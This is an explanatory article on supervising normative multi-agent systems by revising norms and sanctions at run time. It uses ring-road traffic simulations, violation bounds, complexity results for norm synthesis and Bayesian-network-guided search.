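# Revising norms and sanctions at run time to steer autonomous agents toward system-level objectives

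## Norms, sanctions and the supervisor's task

A multi-agent system is a collection of autonomous agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another through it. The agents may be programs, robots, self-driving cars or people, and each follows its own preferences or those of whoever it works for. A normative multi-agent system also has an institution, an authority outside the agents, which sets rules called norms and penalises violations with sanctions, usually numbers such as fines. The institution uses norms to pursue system-level objectives, which are properties of the whole system, such as short journeys or few accidents, that no single agent controls. Norm revision at run time means changing the norms or sanctions while the system operates, in response to how well it is meeting those objectives. The supervisor is the component that monitors the system, judges how well it is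 doing and makes the changes.

*Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems* (Dell'Anna, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Utrecht University, treats the agents that an institution supervises as black boxes that different parties have designed and that may join or leave at any time. The makers of self-driving cars, for instance, are unlikely to agree on common source code, so a city that wants smoother traffic cannot reprogram the cars. It can only prevent or penalize some actions. The thesis does assume that the agents know the norms and consider them when deciding what to do.

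Regimentation makes an action impossible, while sanctioning penalizes it. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) illustrates the difference with a city that wants to keep cars off a certain road. The city can close the road or fine drivers who use it. Closing the road will almost certainly keep drivers off it, even if some still want to enter or try to. But it also limits their autonomy, because it stops even a driver with an excellent reason to be there.

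A fine leaves that driver a choice, but it still affects autonomy. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2017) point out in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* that an agent that violates the norm keeps its freedom to act but has fewer resources afterwards. The institution also loses certainty, because the number of drivers who will pay and carry on depends on what they want and what they are willing to spend, and it has to detect each violation before it can punish it. An important advantage of fines is that they still allow violations, some of which may benefit the system.

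### The two-lane ring road

The Utrecht group's standard example is a ring road with two lanes. When a slow car blocks the outer lane, a faster one may move to the inner lane to pass. A cautious car prefers to go slowly and keep its distance, while a brave one prefers to go fast and drive close to the car in front, even if it has to pay fines. The city council's objectives are a short average loop time and few halted cars. It sets two norms. One forbids driving above 50 km/h, with a fine of €100, and the other requires a gap of at least 2 metres to the car ahead, with a fine of €20.

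The second norm is meant to give a car enough space that it suffers less when the car ahead brakes suddenly, and to make overtaking easier. The two norms do not conflict, because a driver can always obey both, but they interact. In dense traffic, a car may have to slow down to keep its distance, and so end up obeying the speed limit as well.

Real traffic is much more complicated, as Dell'Anna and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper. The ring road is useful because it shows on a small scale how local decisions produce jams that nobody intended. It also forces the council to define its objectives exactly. In the 2020 simulations, the loop-time objective holds if cars take, on average over 25 simulation steps, less than 2.5 times as long as they would on a free road. The other objective holds if fewer than 5% of cars are standing still in light traffic (40 cars), or fewer than 25% in heavy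 traffic (80 cars). Dell'Anna and colleagues chose these cut-offs after trial runs to get a varied set of test problems, so the cut-offs are not an independent standard for good traffic.

A supervisor can fail to meet the system's objective even when every agent obeys the norms. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h, and a designer who wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so stricter enforcement makes more cars miss the target.

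A competent designer would see that this norm is a mistake, but the ring road also has less obvious cases. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, simulated the road with a speed limit as the only norm. Each of four traffic situations could have one of four sanctions, from 0 to 3, giving 256 combinations. With a limit of 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) and three quarters of the drivers cautious, only 10 combinations reached the required level of success. All ten involved some violations in three of the four situations. In light traffic with an obstacle, for example, the violation rate had to lie between 9% and 17%.

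With a limit of 8 metres per second, by contrast, success required full obedience in light traffic with an obstacle. When the population was an even mix of driver types, it also required full obedience in heavy traffic with an obstacle. The paper does not explain these patterns, and they come from one artificial road. They still refute the claim that more obedience is always better, because the effect of obedience depends on what the norm demands, the mix of drivers and the road conditions at the time.

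### Why designers cannot settle the norms in advance

Early research tried to set norms at design time by finding a "social law", a set of restrictions under which the system would provably behave well. According to Dell'Anna's survey of this work, Onn and Tennenholtz represent the system as a graph and compute a part of it within which every agent can reach its goals whatever the others do, while Ågotnes and colleagues model every transition the system can make and treat a norm as the deletion of the bad ones. Such methods are attractive because they end in a proof, but the proof is about the model, and the designer has to include in the model everything that could matter.

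That is unrealistic for an open system, because the designer does not know which agents will join or what they will want. Even if the designer knew each agent fully, their interactions would be hard to foresee. For example, one car's sudden braking can send a wave of slowdowns back through the traffic. Conditions also change. A speed limit that suits dry weather may be wrong in a storm, on the evening of a football match, or once a larger share of the cars drive themselves. The designer can anticipate some of these changes and plan to monitor them, but will not think of others.

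The goals may change too. The Dutch government cut the motorway speed limit to 100 km/h in March 2020 to reduce nitrogen pollution in nature. The old limit may still have worked as a traffic rule, but the government now had another objective. A proof that drivers comply with the limit would not have revealed the problem, which was a mismatch between the limit and the new objective. Dell'Anna concludes more generally that the assumptions behind a norm need to be checked against data from the running system. The operator of a road network also cannot easily shut it down for repairs each time an assumption fails.

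Agents can revise norms themselves at run time, without an institution doing it for them. Lacey and Hexmoor tested this in *Norm Adaptation and Revision in a Multi-Agent System* (2003) by simulating 50 delivery agents in a small city with four signal-controlled junctions. They use "norm" to mean each agent's own policy of obeying or ignoring the signals. A collision stopped the offender for 25 time steps and closed the junction to everyone for the same period. Over 1,000 time steps, the agents completed 360 journeys when all of them obeyed the signals and 372 when none did. When agents switched policy according to whether their own performance was above or below average, the total rose to 390 or 391, depending on the direction of the switch.

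The gain over the better fixed policy is about 5%, but the paper reports a single total for each policy, with no measure of variation between runs. The choice of policy also depends on the objective. Universal obedience produced no collisions, compared with 100 under universal disobedience and 26 or 38 under the adaptive policies. A council that cared mainly about safety would have chosen universal obedience, even though it allowed the fewest journeys. The agents adjusted to their own results, and nobody compared the outcome with what the city wanted, which is the supervisor's task.

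### Contexts, configurations and the loop

A supervisor on the ring road needs to know the current operating context, which is a combination of measurable conditions. The council tracks two, traffic density (low or high) and the presence of an obstacle (yes or no), so there are four contexts.

A configuration specifies what the institution enforces in every context. When the supervisor is revising sanctions, a configuration assigns a sanction to each norm in each context. For instance, it might give the speed norm a sanction of 1 and the distance norm a sanction of 0 when traffic is light and the road clear, and the reverse when traffic is heavy. A sanction of 0 effectively switches the norm off. The number of possible configurations grows quickly. Two norms with four possible sanctions each allow 16 combinations in a single context and 16⁴, or 65,536, across four contexts.

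The designer decides how good a configuration has to be, by fixing an acceptance threshold: the probability of meeting the objectives at which the supervisor stops revising. In symbols, the supervisor is content when

P(all objectives met) ≥ *t*

where *t* is the threshold. In a 2018 study of city traffic, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, give the example of *t* = 0.95 for the joint objective of short travel times and few accidents. The papers call a configuration that reaches the threshold "optimal". "Acceptable" is more accurate, because the search ends at the first one it finds, even if a better one exists. The threshold can also be modest. In the 2020 ring-road experiments it ranged from 0.99 down to 0.5, and at 0.5 an acceptable configuration may fail half the time.

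The supervisor then works in a repeating cycle. Suppose traffic is heavy, an obstacle blocks the outer lane, and both norms carry a sanction of 1. A monitoring component records the context, whether cars obey or violate each norm, and whether each objective holds. One record might show high density, an obstacle present, the speed norm violated, the distance norm obeyed, the loop-time objective met, and the halted-cars objective missed. The component also fines violators. In the simulations, a car fined for breaking a norm can keep breaking it without another fine until it completes the loop.

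As the records accumulate, the supervisor uses them to train a probability model, the Norm Bayesian Network, which estimates how likely the system is to meet its objectives in each context and how that likelihood varies with obedience to each norm. In the 2018 version, the supervisor waits until new data hardly change the estimates. It then compares the probability of success with the threshold. If the system falls short, the supervisor picks the context in which failure is most likely and chooses an untried option to enforce there, such as a sanction of 2 for speeding. The institution enforces the change, the monitor records its effects, and the cycle repeats. If none of the untried options fits what the supervisor has learned, it picks an untried one at random. Once it has tried every option, it uses the best one it found.

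The supervisor cannot know how good a configuration is until it has enforced it. Real drivers would have to live through each poor guess, so the experiments count how many revisions a method needs before it finds an acceptable configuration. The loop also makes the generous assumptions that the monitor misses no violations and that the population and its habits stay the same, since otherwise old records would be misleading. The objectives must be measurable, though not necessarily by machine. Dell'Anna allows objectives such as user satisfaction, for which people have to supply the measurements, but requires that a computer can check compliance with the norms.

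### What a supervisor can revise

The simplest thing to change is which norms are active. In the 2018 city study, the council can oblige self-driving cars to use an adaptive or a static navigation service, and junctions to use adaptive lights, static lights or priority signs. It can also prescribe nothing for either, which gives 12 possible sets of norms for each context. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe the norms as regimented, but the cars follow the prescribed routes only 80% of the time, so the term is looser here than for the closed road. A supervisor that can switch norms off can remove what they call a harmful norm, one that makes success less likely when in force, whether or not agents obey it.

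The supervisor can instead keep the norms and change the size of the sanctions for violating them, as in the ring-road studies of 2019 and 2020. On the 10 km road with the 15 km/h limit, cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5 would lead more drivers to break the limit, which the objective requires in that case. Driving at 20 km/h would still be a violation.

The supervisor can instead change the content of a norm, and so what counts as a violation. Dell'Anna and colleagues classify these changes by comparing the courses of events that violate the old and new norms. If the new norm forbids only some of what the old one did, and nothing else, the change is a relaxation. If it forbids everything the old one did and more, the change is a strengthening. Any other change is an alteration. The 15 km/h limit could be relaxed by raising it to 20, by applying it only when traffic is heavy, or by lifting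 it halfway along the road. Reversing the right of way on a narrow stretch where cars meet head-on would be an alteration. It forbids some things the old rule allowed and allows some it forbade, so its effects are harder to predict.

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) studies how to rewrite norms using records of agents' behaviour. The norms are conditional prohibitions, which come into force when some condition holds and lapse at a deadline, like a speed limit that applies from when a car enters the city centre until it leaves. Dell'Anna and colleagues say that new sanctions will not always be enough and that sometimes the norm itself has to change. Their 2020 supervisor revises only sanctions, and they leave combining the two kinds of revision to future work.

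## What can be proved about sanctions and about the search

Proofs can replace some of the supervisor's trial and error. Before it fines anyone, an institution that knows what agents want and how much they would pay for it can calculate a limit on how many will break a norm. Researchers have also proved results about the search, including how hard it is to compute a good norm from a model of the system or from records of behaviour.

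### What an agent will pay for

Dell'Anna and colleagues built their 2020 supervisor around a simple model of a rational agent. Each norm governs one aspect of behaviour, and each aspect can take a few values. A driver on the ring road might choose a speed of 50 or 100 km/h and a gap of 1 or 2 metres. A state of affairs fixes one value for each aspect. The agent ranks states of affairs together with budgets, which are the amounts it is willing to spend, if necessary, on each value. One entry in a driver's ranking might be

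(100 km/h, budget 1), (2 metres, budget 0)

which means going fast with a safe gap, and paying up to 1 for the speed and nothing for the gap.

Agents can order these entries by money or by state. A money-first agent prefers the entry with the smaller total budget, so it never pays a fine to get what it wants. A state-first agent ranks entries by how much it likes their states, and compares costs only between two ways of reaching the same state. An agent can also mix the two, like a driver who puts speed first as long as it costs no more than 1, and money first beyond that. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that all these rankings are complete (the agent can compare any two entries) and transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

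When the institution enforces a set of norms, the agent discards every entry that violates a norm and has too small a budget for the sanction. It then acts on its highest-ranked remaining entry. Some entries always remain, because obeying every norm incurs no sanction. The agent has a reason to violate a norm if at least one of its top remaining entries violates that norm.

Suppose a driver prefers 100 km/h to 50 and would pay up to 1 for the difference. If the limit is 50 km/h, this driver has a reason to speed when the sanction is 1 but slows down when it is 2. Having a reason to violate does not always lead to a violation, because an agent that ranks speeding and obeying equally may choose either.

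The model treats a fine as a price the agent is certain to pay, so it does not fit drivers who hope to escape detection. The institution also needs to know the agents' rankings, at least for the behaviour it regulates. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that agents might declare their preferences when they enter the system, or the institution might learn them from past choices. They assume the resulting estimate is accurate. Declarations may be unreliable where interests conflict, because a driver who wants low fines has a motive to understate what they would pay.

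### The violation bound

The violation bound is the share of agents with a reason to violate a norm at the current sanctions. Suppose the population consists of several types of agent, and a share *dᵢ* of it belongs to type *i*. Then

violation bound = Σ *dᵢ* × *rᵢ*

where *rᵢ* is 1 if type *i* has a reason to violate the norm and 0 if it does not. When there is one norm and every agent would like to violate it, *rᵢ* is 1 exactly when the agent's budget is at least as large as the sanction. The bound is then the share of agents who can afford the fine.

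Dell'Anna and colleagues (2019) give the example of a population of agents that would all prefer to violate a norm. Of these agents, 60% have a budget of 2, 30% have a budget of 3, and 10% have a budget of 0.

| Sanction | Agents with a reason to violate | Violation bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone | 100% |
| 1 | those with budgets of 2 or 3 | 90% |
| 2 | those with budgets of 2 or 3 | 90% |
| 3 | those with a budget of 3 | 30% |
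| 4 | nobody | 0% |

Raising the sanction from 1 to 2 does not change the bound, but the next increase lowers it by 60 percentage points. The 2019 paper states that a sanction equal to the largest budget deters everyone. Under that paper's own decision rule, however, an agent will accept a sanction equal to its budget, so the sanction must be at least one unit higher, as the 2020 paper correctly states. In this example, the error would leave 30% of the population with a reason to violate the norm.

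The bound limits the actual violation rate only if agents who want to obey can do so. Dell'Anna and colleagues call a norm "well defined" if its violation rate never exceeds the share of agents with a reason to violate it. This is an assumption about the norm that the model doesn't guarantee. Their counterexample is a minimum speed of 70 km/h. Even if every driver wants to go faster, dense traffic can force them all below the minimum, so the violation rate is positive when the bound is 0. The distance norm seems to have the same problem, because a car that changes lanes can close the gap another driver was keeping, although the paper treats this norm as well defined.

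The bound can also be much too high. Every driver on a crowded road may want to speed without any of them being able to. Indifference can also inflate the bound. In one population in the 2020 simulations, 75% of the drivers are cautious, meaning that they put money first and have no preference between fast and slow at equal cost. When the sanction for speeding is 0, they have a reason to speed in the model's sense, and the bound is 100%. But the simulation breaks ties with a fixed rule that makes these drivers go slowly, so at most a quarter of the population sets out to speed. With a sanction of 1, the bound drops to 17%.

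### Raising one sanction at a time

With a single norm, raising the sanction can never give more agents a reason to violate it. With several norms, raising the sanction for one might push agents to violate another. Proposition 3 of the 2020 paper rules this out if all agents have consistent preferences. In that case, raising the sanction for one norm and leaving the others unchanged does not raise the violation bound for any norm.

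An agent's preferences are consistent if its preference between two values of one aspect does not depend on the other aspects. A consistent driver who prefers 100 km/h to 50 with a short gap also prefers it with a long one. To see why this matters, consider a driver who likes speeding and likes tailgating, but finds the combination frightening. This driver ranks the four possibilities as follows, from best to worst:

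1. fast with a safe gap
2. slow and close behind the car ahead
3. slow with a safe gap
4. fast and close behind the car ahead

Suppose the driver would pay up to 2 for each violation, and both fines are 1. The driver speeds, keeps a safe distance and pays 1. The council then raises the fine for speeding to 3, which is more than the driver would pay, so the driver moves to the second option, which is to slow down and tailgate for a fine of 1. If everyone on the road has these preferences, the violation bound for speeding falls from 100% to 0%, and the bound for tailgating rises from 0% to 100%. The driver's ranking is complete and transitive, so the driver is rational in the model's sense.

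Consistency prevents this for state-first agents because each fine determines only whether the agent can afford to break that one norm. If the agent ranks the possible gaps in the same order at every speed, it picks the best gap it can afford however fast it goes, so a higher fine for speeding doesn't affect that choice. Money-first agents violate a norm only when doing so is free, so raising the fine on another norm won't make them start paying. The published proof is by contradiction and also covers the mixed rankings.

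The result also depends on the assumption that the agent has a separate budget for each norm. Suppose a driver with consistent preferences has a total budget of 1 and values speeding more than tailgating. If both fines are 1, the driver spends the money on speeding. If the fine for speeding rises to 2, the driver spends it on tailgating instead. The model excludes this case by construction, but a delivery company with a fixed allowance for fines might behave this way.

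Proposition 3 concerns the bound on the violation rate, and the observed rate can move differently. Suppose 90% of drivers have a reason to tailgate and 20% do. The council raises the fine for speeding, traffic slows, cars bunch together, and the rate of tailgating rises to 40%. This is consistent with the proposition because the bound is still 90%.

The gap between the bound and the actual violation rate can also mislead a supervisor that chooses sanctions from the bound, as the 2020 algorithm does. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a case in which 30% of agents violate a norm with a sanction of 0, and the supervisor is trying to reduce violations. It chooses a sanction of 4 because only that one has a bound below 30%. A sanction of 2 would also have lowered the actual rate, but the supervisor can find that out only by trying it. If the system works best with about 10% violations, the sanction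 of 4 has reduced them too far, and the supervisor needs further revisions to bring them back up.

The model's strongest guarantee is that all agents obey if every norm is well defined and every sanction exceeds the largest budget. This is useful only when full obedience serves the system's objectives, which it did not on the road with the 15 km/h limit.

### The number of configurations

Suppose budgets are whole numbers from 0 to *B*. The supervisor then has *B* + 2 sanctions to consider for each norm, from 0 to *B* + 1, because at *B* + 1 nobody can pay and a higher fine changes nothing. With *n* norms, the number of possible sanction sets in one context is

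(*B* + 2)ⁿ

For *B* = 2 and ten norms, that is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. A supervisor testing each for one day would need about 2,900 years.

Having *m* contexts multiplies the exponent by *m*, giving (*B* + 2)ⁿᵐ configurations, so ten norms in four contexts allow 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴. The number of contexts doubles with each yes-or-no condition the council tracks. In their 2020 experiments, Dell'Anna and colleagues used two of the four ring-road contexts, reducing the number of configurations from 65,536 to 256, which made it practical to start a search from every one.

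The supervisor needs fewer tests than these counts suggest if the contexts are independent, so that fines in light traffic, for example, have no effect on what happens in heavy traffic. It can then find the best sanction set for each context separately and combine the results, which takes at most *m* × (*B* + 2)ⁿ tests. For the ring road with two norms and four contexts, that is 64 tests instead of 65,536. Real contexts are not fully independent, since a jam that forms in heavy traffic may last after the traffic thins out. The number of tests also still grows exponentially with the number of norms, so ten norms and four contexts would require about four million tests.

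The share of acceptable configurations matters as well as the total. A supervisor that tries configurations in random order, without repeats, needs on average

(*N* + 1) / (*K* + 1)

tests to find an acceptable one, where *N* is the number of configurations and *K* the number of acceptable ones. If 1% of 65,536 configurations are acceptable, the average is about 100. If only one is, it is almost 33,000. Without some assumption about how similar configurations perform, no method can guarantee to do better than random order, because the acceptable ones could be anywhere. The supervisor is certain to stop eventually, since the list is finite and it does not repeat itself. But any faster search has to exploit some regularity in the system, and whether a real system has that regularity is a question for experiments.

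The agent model grows quickly with the number of norms too. A driver who chooses among three speeds and three gaps, with three possible budgets for each, has 81 entries to rank. Ten norms of the same kind would give about 3.5 billion. Dell'Anna and colleagues accept that complete rankings will often be infeasible outside small domains, and propose using partial rankings, which give a looser bound.

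### Finding a norm that separates good behaviour from bad

Revising sanctions assumes that the institution already has suitable norms. Finding them can be difficult because objectives and norms are often about different things. A city that wants fewer collisions has to prohibit something drivers control, such as speeding, because no driver fully controls whether a collision happens.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, asked how hard it is to find such a norm from data. The data are traces, which are sequences of states that record behaviour. Each trace is labelled good or bad according to whether the system met its objective. The task is to choose the condition, the forbidden states and the deadline of a conditional prohibition so that every bad trace violates it and no good trace does. A trace violates the prohibition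 if the condition holds at some point and a forbidden state occurs then or later, with no deadline in between.

Sometimes no such norm exists. Suppose the good trace is A, B, C and the bad one is A, A, B, C, as might happen if a car waited at a junction for two moments instead of one. Whether a trace violates a conditional prohibition does not depend on how long a state lasts, so the good trace violates every prohibition that the bad one does.

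Deciding whether a separating norm exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. This problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed norm by going through the traces. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for all of them. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, so the result does not settle how much time the problem requires.

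The proof shows that anyone who could find separating norms could also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT puzzle has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true". Solving it means deciding whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. To translate the puzzle into traces, Dell'Anna and colleagues introduce two special states, *s* and *t*. For each variable, they also add a state *u*, which stands for "true", and a state *v*, which stands for "false".

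- The trace *s*, *t* is bad, while *s* alone and *t* alone are good. Any solution must therefore use *s* as the condition and *t* as the forbidden state.
- For each variable, the trace *s*, *v*, *u*, *t* is good. A deadline must occur between *s* and *t*, so at least one of *u* and *v* is a deadline.
- For each variable, the trace *s*, *v*, *t*, *s*, *u*, *t* is bad. At least one of the two stretches from *s* to *t* must be free of deadlines, so *u* and *v* cannot both be deadlines.
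- For each clause, there is a good trace that starts with *s*, passes through the three states named in the clause, and ends with *t*. At least one of the three must be a deadline.

A few more good traces rule out *u* and *v* as conditions or forbidden states. Only the deadlines are left to choose, and choosing them amounts to assigning true or false to each variable. The clause traces are classified correctly exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. In traffic terms, *s* could be entering a restricted zone, *t* speeding, and the other states landmarks, and the hard part is working out which landmarks mark the end of the zone.

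The same paper proves that finding a separating obligation is NP-complete, as is finding a set of norms of limited size. An institution may want to change a rule as little as possible because people have already accepted it, so the paper also considers whether any norm within a given distance of the current one separates the traces. Distance could be, for example, the number of alternatives that the revision adds to or removes from the norm's three parts. This problem is also NP-complete. If the permitted distance is large enough to include every norm, it becomes the original problem.

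These are worst-case results about perfect separation. The proof uses traces that encode logic puzzles, and traffic records may be far easier to separate. An institution may also accept a norm that misclassifies a few traces, and the 2022 work on rewriting norms therefore uses a polynomial-time heuristic. Even a norm that fits the traces perfectly may still fail, because the traces show how agents behaved before it was introduced. For example, a norm against speeding may separate past collisions from safe journeys but fail if drivers ignore it or respond in a new and equally dangerous way.

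### Norms computed from a model

Earlier research on social laws addressed a similar problem using a model of the system instead of data. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied laws that a designer fixes in advance so that many programs by different programmers can coexist, and applied the idea to mobile robots. Agents need to be able to travel between certain states, called focal states, which for warehouse robots might be the loading bays. A useful law ensures that an agent in one focal state can always reach another, whatever the other agents do within the law. It has to forbid enough to stop the others from blocking the way, but not so much that the agent gets stuck.

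Finding a useful social law is also NP-complete. Dell'Anna and colleagues cite later work by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, who express objectives in a logic of what groups of agents can bring about over time. In general, deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete in their setting too, but it takes polynomial time when the objective involves only simple facts about states.

Sometimes no fixed set of norms can meet the designer's objectives. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Normative Multiagent Systems* with an example in which two customers want an item from a producer who can make only one at a time. The objectives are that every request can be met and that every request eventually will be met. A static system of norms always forbids the same actions in the same state, so when both customers are waiting, it can forbid serving the first, forbid serving the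 second, or forbid neither. Either ban leaves one customer with nothing, and if there is no ban, the producer may serve the same customer every time. A norm that changes over time solves the problem by making the producer alternate between the customers.

A configuration enforces the same sanctions whenever the same context recurs, so it is static in Huang and colleagues' sense. For an objective such as taking turns, there may therefore be no acceptable configuration for the supervisor to find unless the designer includes whose turn it is in the context. The changing norms in Huang and colleagues' example also differ from run-time revision, because the designer works out the whole schedule of changes beforehand.

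Allowing norms to change makes them harder to compute. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable dynamic norm system exists is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can exist, whereas for NP-complete problems this is still unproven. Reassuringly, their proof also limits the number of different normative situations the designer could need. But they measure difficulty against the number of states in the model, which is itself enormous. On a road with 80 cars, each either fast or slow, there are about 10²⁴ combinations of speeds alone.

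Huang and colleagues treat norms as hard constraints and assume that all agents conform. They mention penalties for violations as a possible extension. Their proofs therefore cover what happens if agents obey, but do not establish whether any fine would persuade agents to obey.

### Norms that agents have a reason to follow

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, deals with that problem by looking for rules under which self-interested people produce an outcome the designer wants. Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, apply it to norms and sanctions. They ask whether a given set of norms and sanctions affects rational agents as the designer expects, and whether any such set exists.

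Their answer relies on the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone. An agent in the budget model considers only its own ranking and the fines, while in a game its best choice also depends on what the others do. For example, moving to the inner lane is a good choice only if the other drivers do not all move there too. A set of norms and sanctions implements a desired behaviour if every equilibrium produces that behaviour. The definition requires this of every equilibrium because the designer cannot choose which one the agents will end up in.

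Bulling and Dastani had set out the approach in a 2011 conference paper, *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, with a small example. Two agents each show heads or tails. In one version, each gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, but the designer wants them to match. Without norms, both equilibria are mismatches. The designer then adds a norm that counts a mismatch as a violation, and a sanction that changes one of the facts about the resulting state. This lowers each agent's payoff for a mismatch to −1, so the two matching outcomes become the equilibria.

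The sanction in this example makes the mismatched moves unavailable, so it is closer to regimentation than to a fine. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that sanctions of this kind can steer agents in almost any direction, because they can change the facts that agents care about. They suggest limiting which facts a sanction may change, which would make the mechanism weaker but more natural. Another weakness is that their 2011 definition counts a set of norms as a success if it leaves the game with no equilibrium, because every equilibrium is then trivially acceptable.

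Bulling and Dastani's two questions both appear to be harder than the NP-complete problems above. Checking a given set of norms means showing that, for every combination of strategies, either the outcome is acceptable or there is an agent that would gain by deviating. The existence question adds another layer by asking whether there is a set of norms for which this holds. The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by such alternations between "there is" and "for every". NP is on its first level, and Bulling and Dastani prove that checking is complete for the second (Π₂ᵖ) and existence for the third (Σ₃ᵖ). If NP-complete problems could be solved in polynomial time, these problems could be too.

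Perelli (2019), in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, considers a designer who wants norms that rule out all the bad equilibria or, less ambitiously, norms that create at least one good equilibrium. Perelli proves that suitable restrictions exist for every admissible instance of the problem, and then looks for those with the lowest cost. The designer may incur this cost once, when introducing a restriction, or repeatedly.

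Bulling and Dastani's method requires the designer to know the possible states, the starting state, and the effect of every combination of actions. The designer also needs a list of the preferences that agents might have, which they write in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car eventually reaches its exit". The designer doesn't need to know which of these preferences the agents actually have, because the norms have to work for all of them. But the guarantee no longer applies if a new agent has a preference that is not on the list.

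The method also assumes that agents reach an equilibrium, but the proofs do not show how. The definition in the 2011 version protects against one agent changing its strategy, but not against several doing so together. Bulling and Dastani left group deviations to future work, along with the case in which only some agents are rational.

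## How the supervisor learns and chooses which norms to enforce

A supervisor can learn from the running system which norms help and when. It then doesn't need the estimate of what agents will pay that the violation bound requires, or the list of what they might want that mechanism design requires. In 2018, Dell'Anna and colleagues designed such a supervisor for a city council that can choose among 12 sets of norms for navigation and junctions. The supervisor stores what it learns in a Bayesian network, which guides its search for an acceptable configuration. Later versions use the same method to revise fines.

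### The Norm Bayesian Network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows between them. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The Norm Bayesian Network has three kinds of node:

- Context nodes stand for measurable conditions. The city has two: time (day or night) and weather (normal or extreme).
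- Norm nodes stand for norms, and each is obeyed, violated or disabled. A norm is disabled when the institution is not enforcing it.
- Objective nodes stand for the system-level objectives, and each is true or false.

Arrows can run from contexts to norms, from contexts to objectives, and from norms to objectives. The network can therefore represent bad weather making drivers less obedient, or disobedience slowing the traffic, but not slow traffic making drivers more obedient. The probability of a complete state of the system, with context values *c*, norm values *n* and objective values *o*, is

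P(*c*, *n*, *o*) = Π P(*cᵢ*) × Π P(*nⱼ* | *c*) × Π P(*oₖ* | *c*, *n*)

where each Π multiplies over all nodes of one kind.

This formula treats norms as independent once the context is known, but on the ring road a car that keeps its distance in dense traffic often has to obey the speed limit too. It also treats objectives as independent once the context and the norms are known. If two objectives each hold 70% of the time, the formula gives a 49% chance that both hold, but the true figure would be 70% if they always succeeded and failed together. Counting joint successes directly avoids this error.

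The monitor's log supplies the data. Dell'Anna gives a sample for the ring road:

| Traffic | Obstacle | Speed limit | Safe distance | Loop-time objective | Halted-cars objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | yes | violated | obeyed | met | missed |
| low | no | obeyed | violated | missed | missed |
| high | yes | violated | obeyed | met | missed |
| high | no | obeyed | obeyed | met | met |

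The papers rely on standard learning methods, the simplest of which is counting. Suppose 200 records show heavy traffic, an obstacle, a violated speed limit and a safe distance, and the loop-time objective holds in 60 of them. The entry in that objective's table is then 60/200, or 0.3. Bayesian learning starts from a prior guess, which the records gradually outweigh, so an entry with few records stays close to the guess.

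An objective's table needs a row for every combination of context and norm values. With two yes-or-no conditions and *n* norms, that is

4 × 3ⁿ rows

The city's five norms give 972 rows for each objective, and ten norms would give 236,196. Every row needs its own records, so the amount of data required also grows exponentially with the number of norms. In the city, only 140 of the 972 rows can occur, because the council cannot enforce both navigation norms, or more than one junction norm, at once. With ten compatible norms, no rows would be ruled out this way.

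One remedy is to leave out some arrows. In *Requirements-driven evolution of sociotechnical systems via probabilistic reasoning and hill climbing*, Dell'Anna, Dalpiaz and Dastani (2019) arrange a similar city's requirements in a tree and draw arrows to an objective only from requirements that the designer expects to contribute to it. One objective is that fewer than seven cars a week abandon the council's navigation service. Only two of the eleven requirements have arrows to it, so its table has 36 rows instead of more than 700,000. But the network cannot capture a direct effect that the designer did not anticipate.

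### One round of the search

The supervisor first waits for the probabilities to settle, meaning that a new record changes them by less than a small amount δ. Settled probabilities do not prove that the agents are behaving consistently. If an entry is a proportion based on *k* records, one more record can change it by at most 1/(*k* + 1), so with δ = 0.001 it counts as settled after 1,000 records, whatever they contain. An entry that receives no records also counts as settled, because it does not change.

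The supervisor then compares the probability of success with the acceptance threshold. In the 2019 version, it weights each context by how often it occurs:

P(success) = Σ P(*c*) × P(success | *c*, norms enforced in *c*)

Here is an invented example for the city.

| Context | Share of the time | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Day, normal weather | 55% | 90% |
| Day, extreme weather | 5% | 40% |
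| Night, normal weather | 35% | 95% |
| Night, extreme weather | 5% | 80% |

The weighted average is about 89%, below the 95% threshold, so the supervisor has to revise something. It picks the most problematic context, the one with the highest probability of failure, regardless of how rare it is. Here that is daytime in extreme weather. Even norms that always worked there would raise the average only to 92%. Ordinary days cause more of the failures, but the supervisor doesn't address them until they have the highest probability of failure.

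The published formula for this step is ambiguous. Read literally, it finds the context in which all the objectives are most likely to fail together, so a context with constant delays but few accidents would score zero. In the 2019 threshold test, however, the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1, so failure presumably means missing at least one objective.

Next, the supervisor diagnoses the failure. It considers every combination of obeyed and violated norms among those it is enforcing in that context. With two norms there are four combinations, such as "navigation norm violated, junction norm obeyed". The supervisor takes the most probable combination, given that the objectives were missed, as its explanation for the failure.

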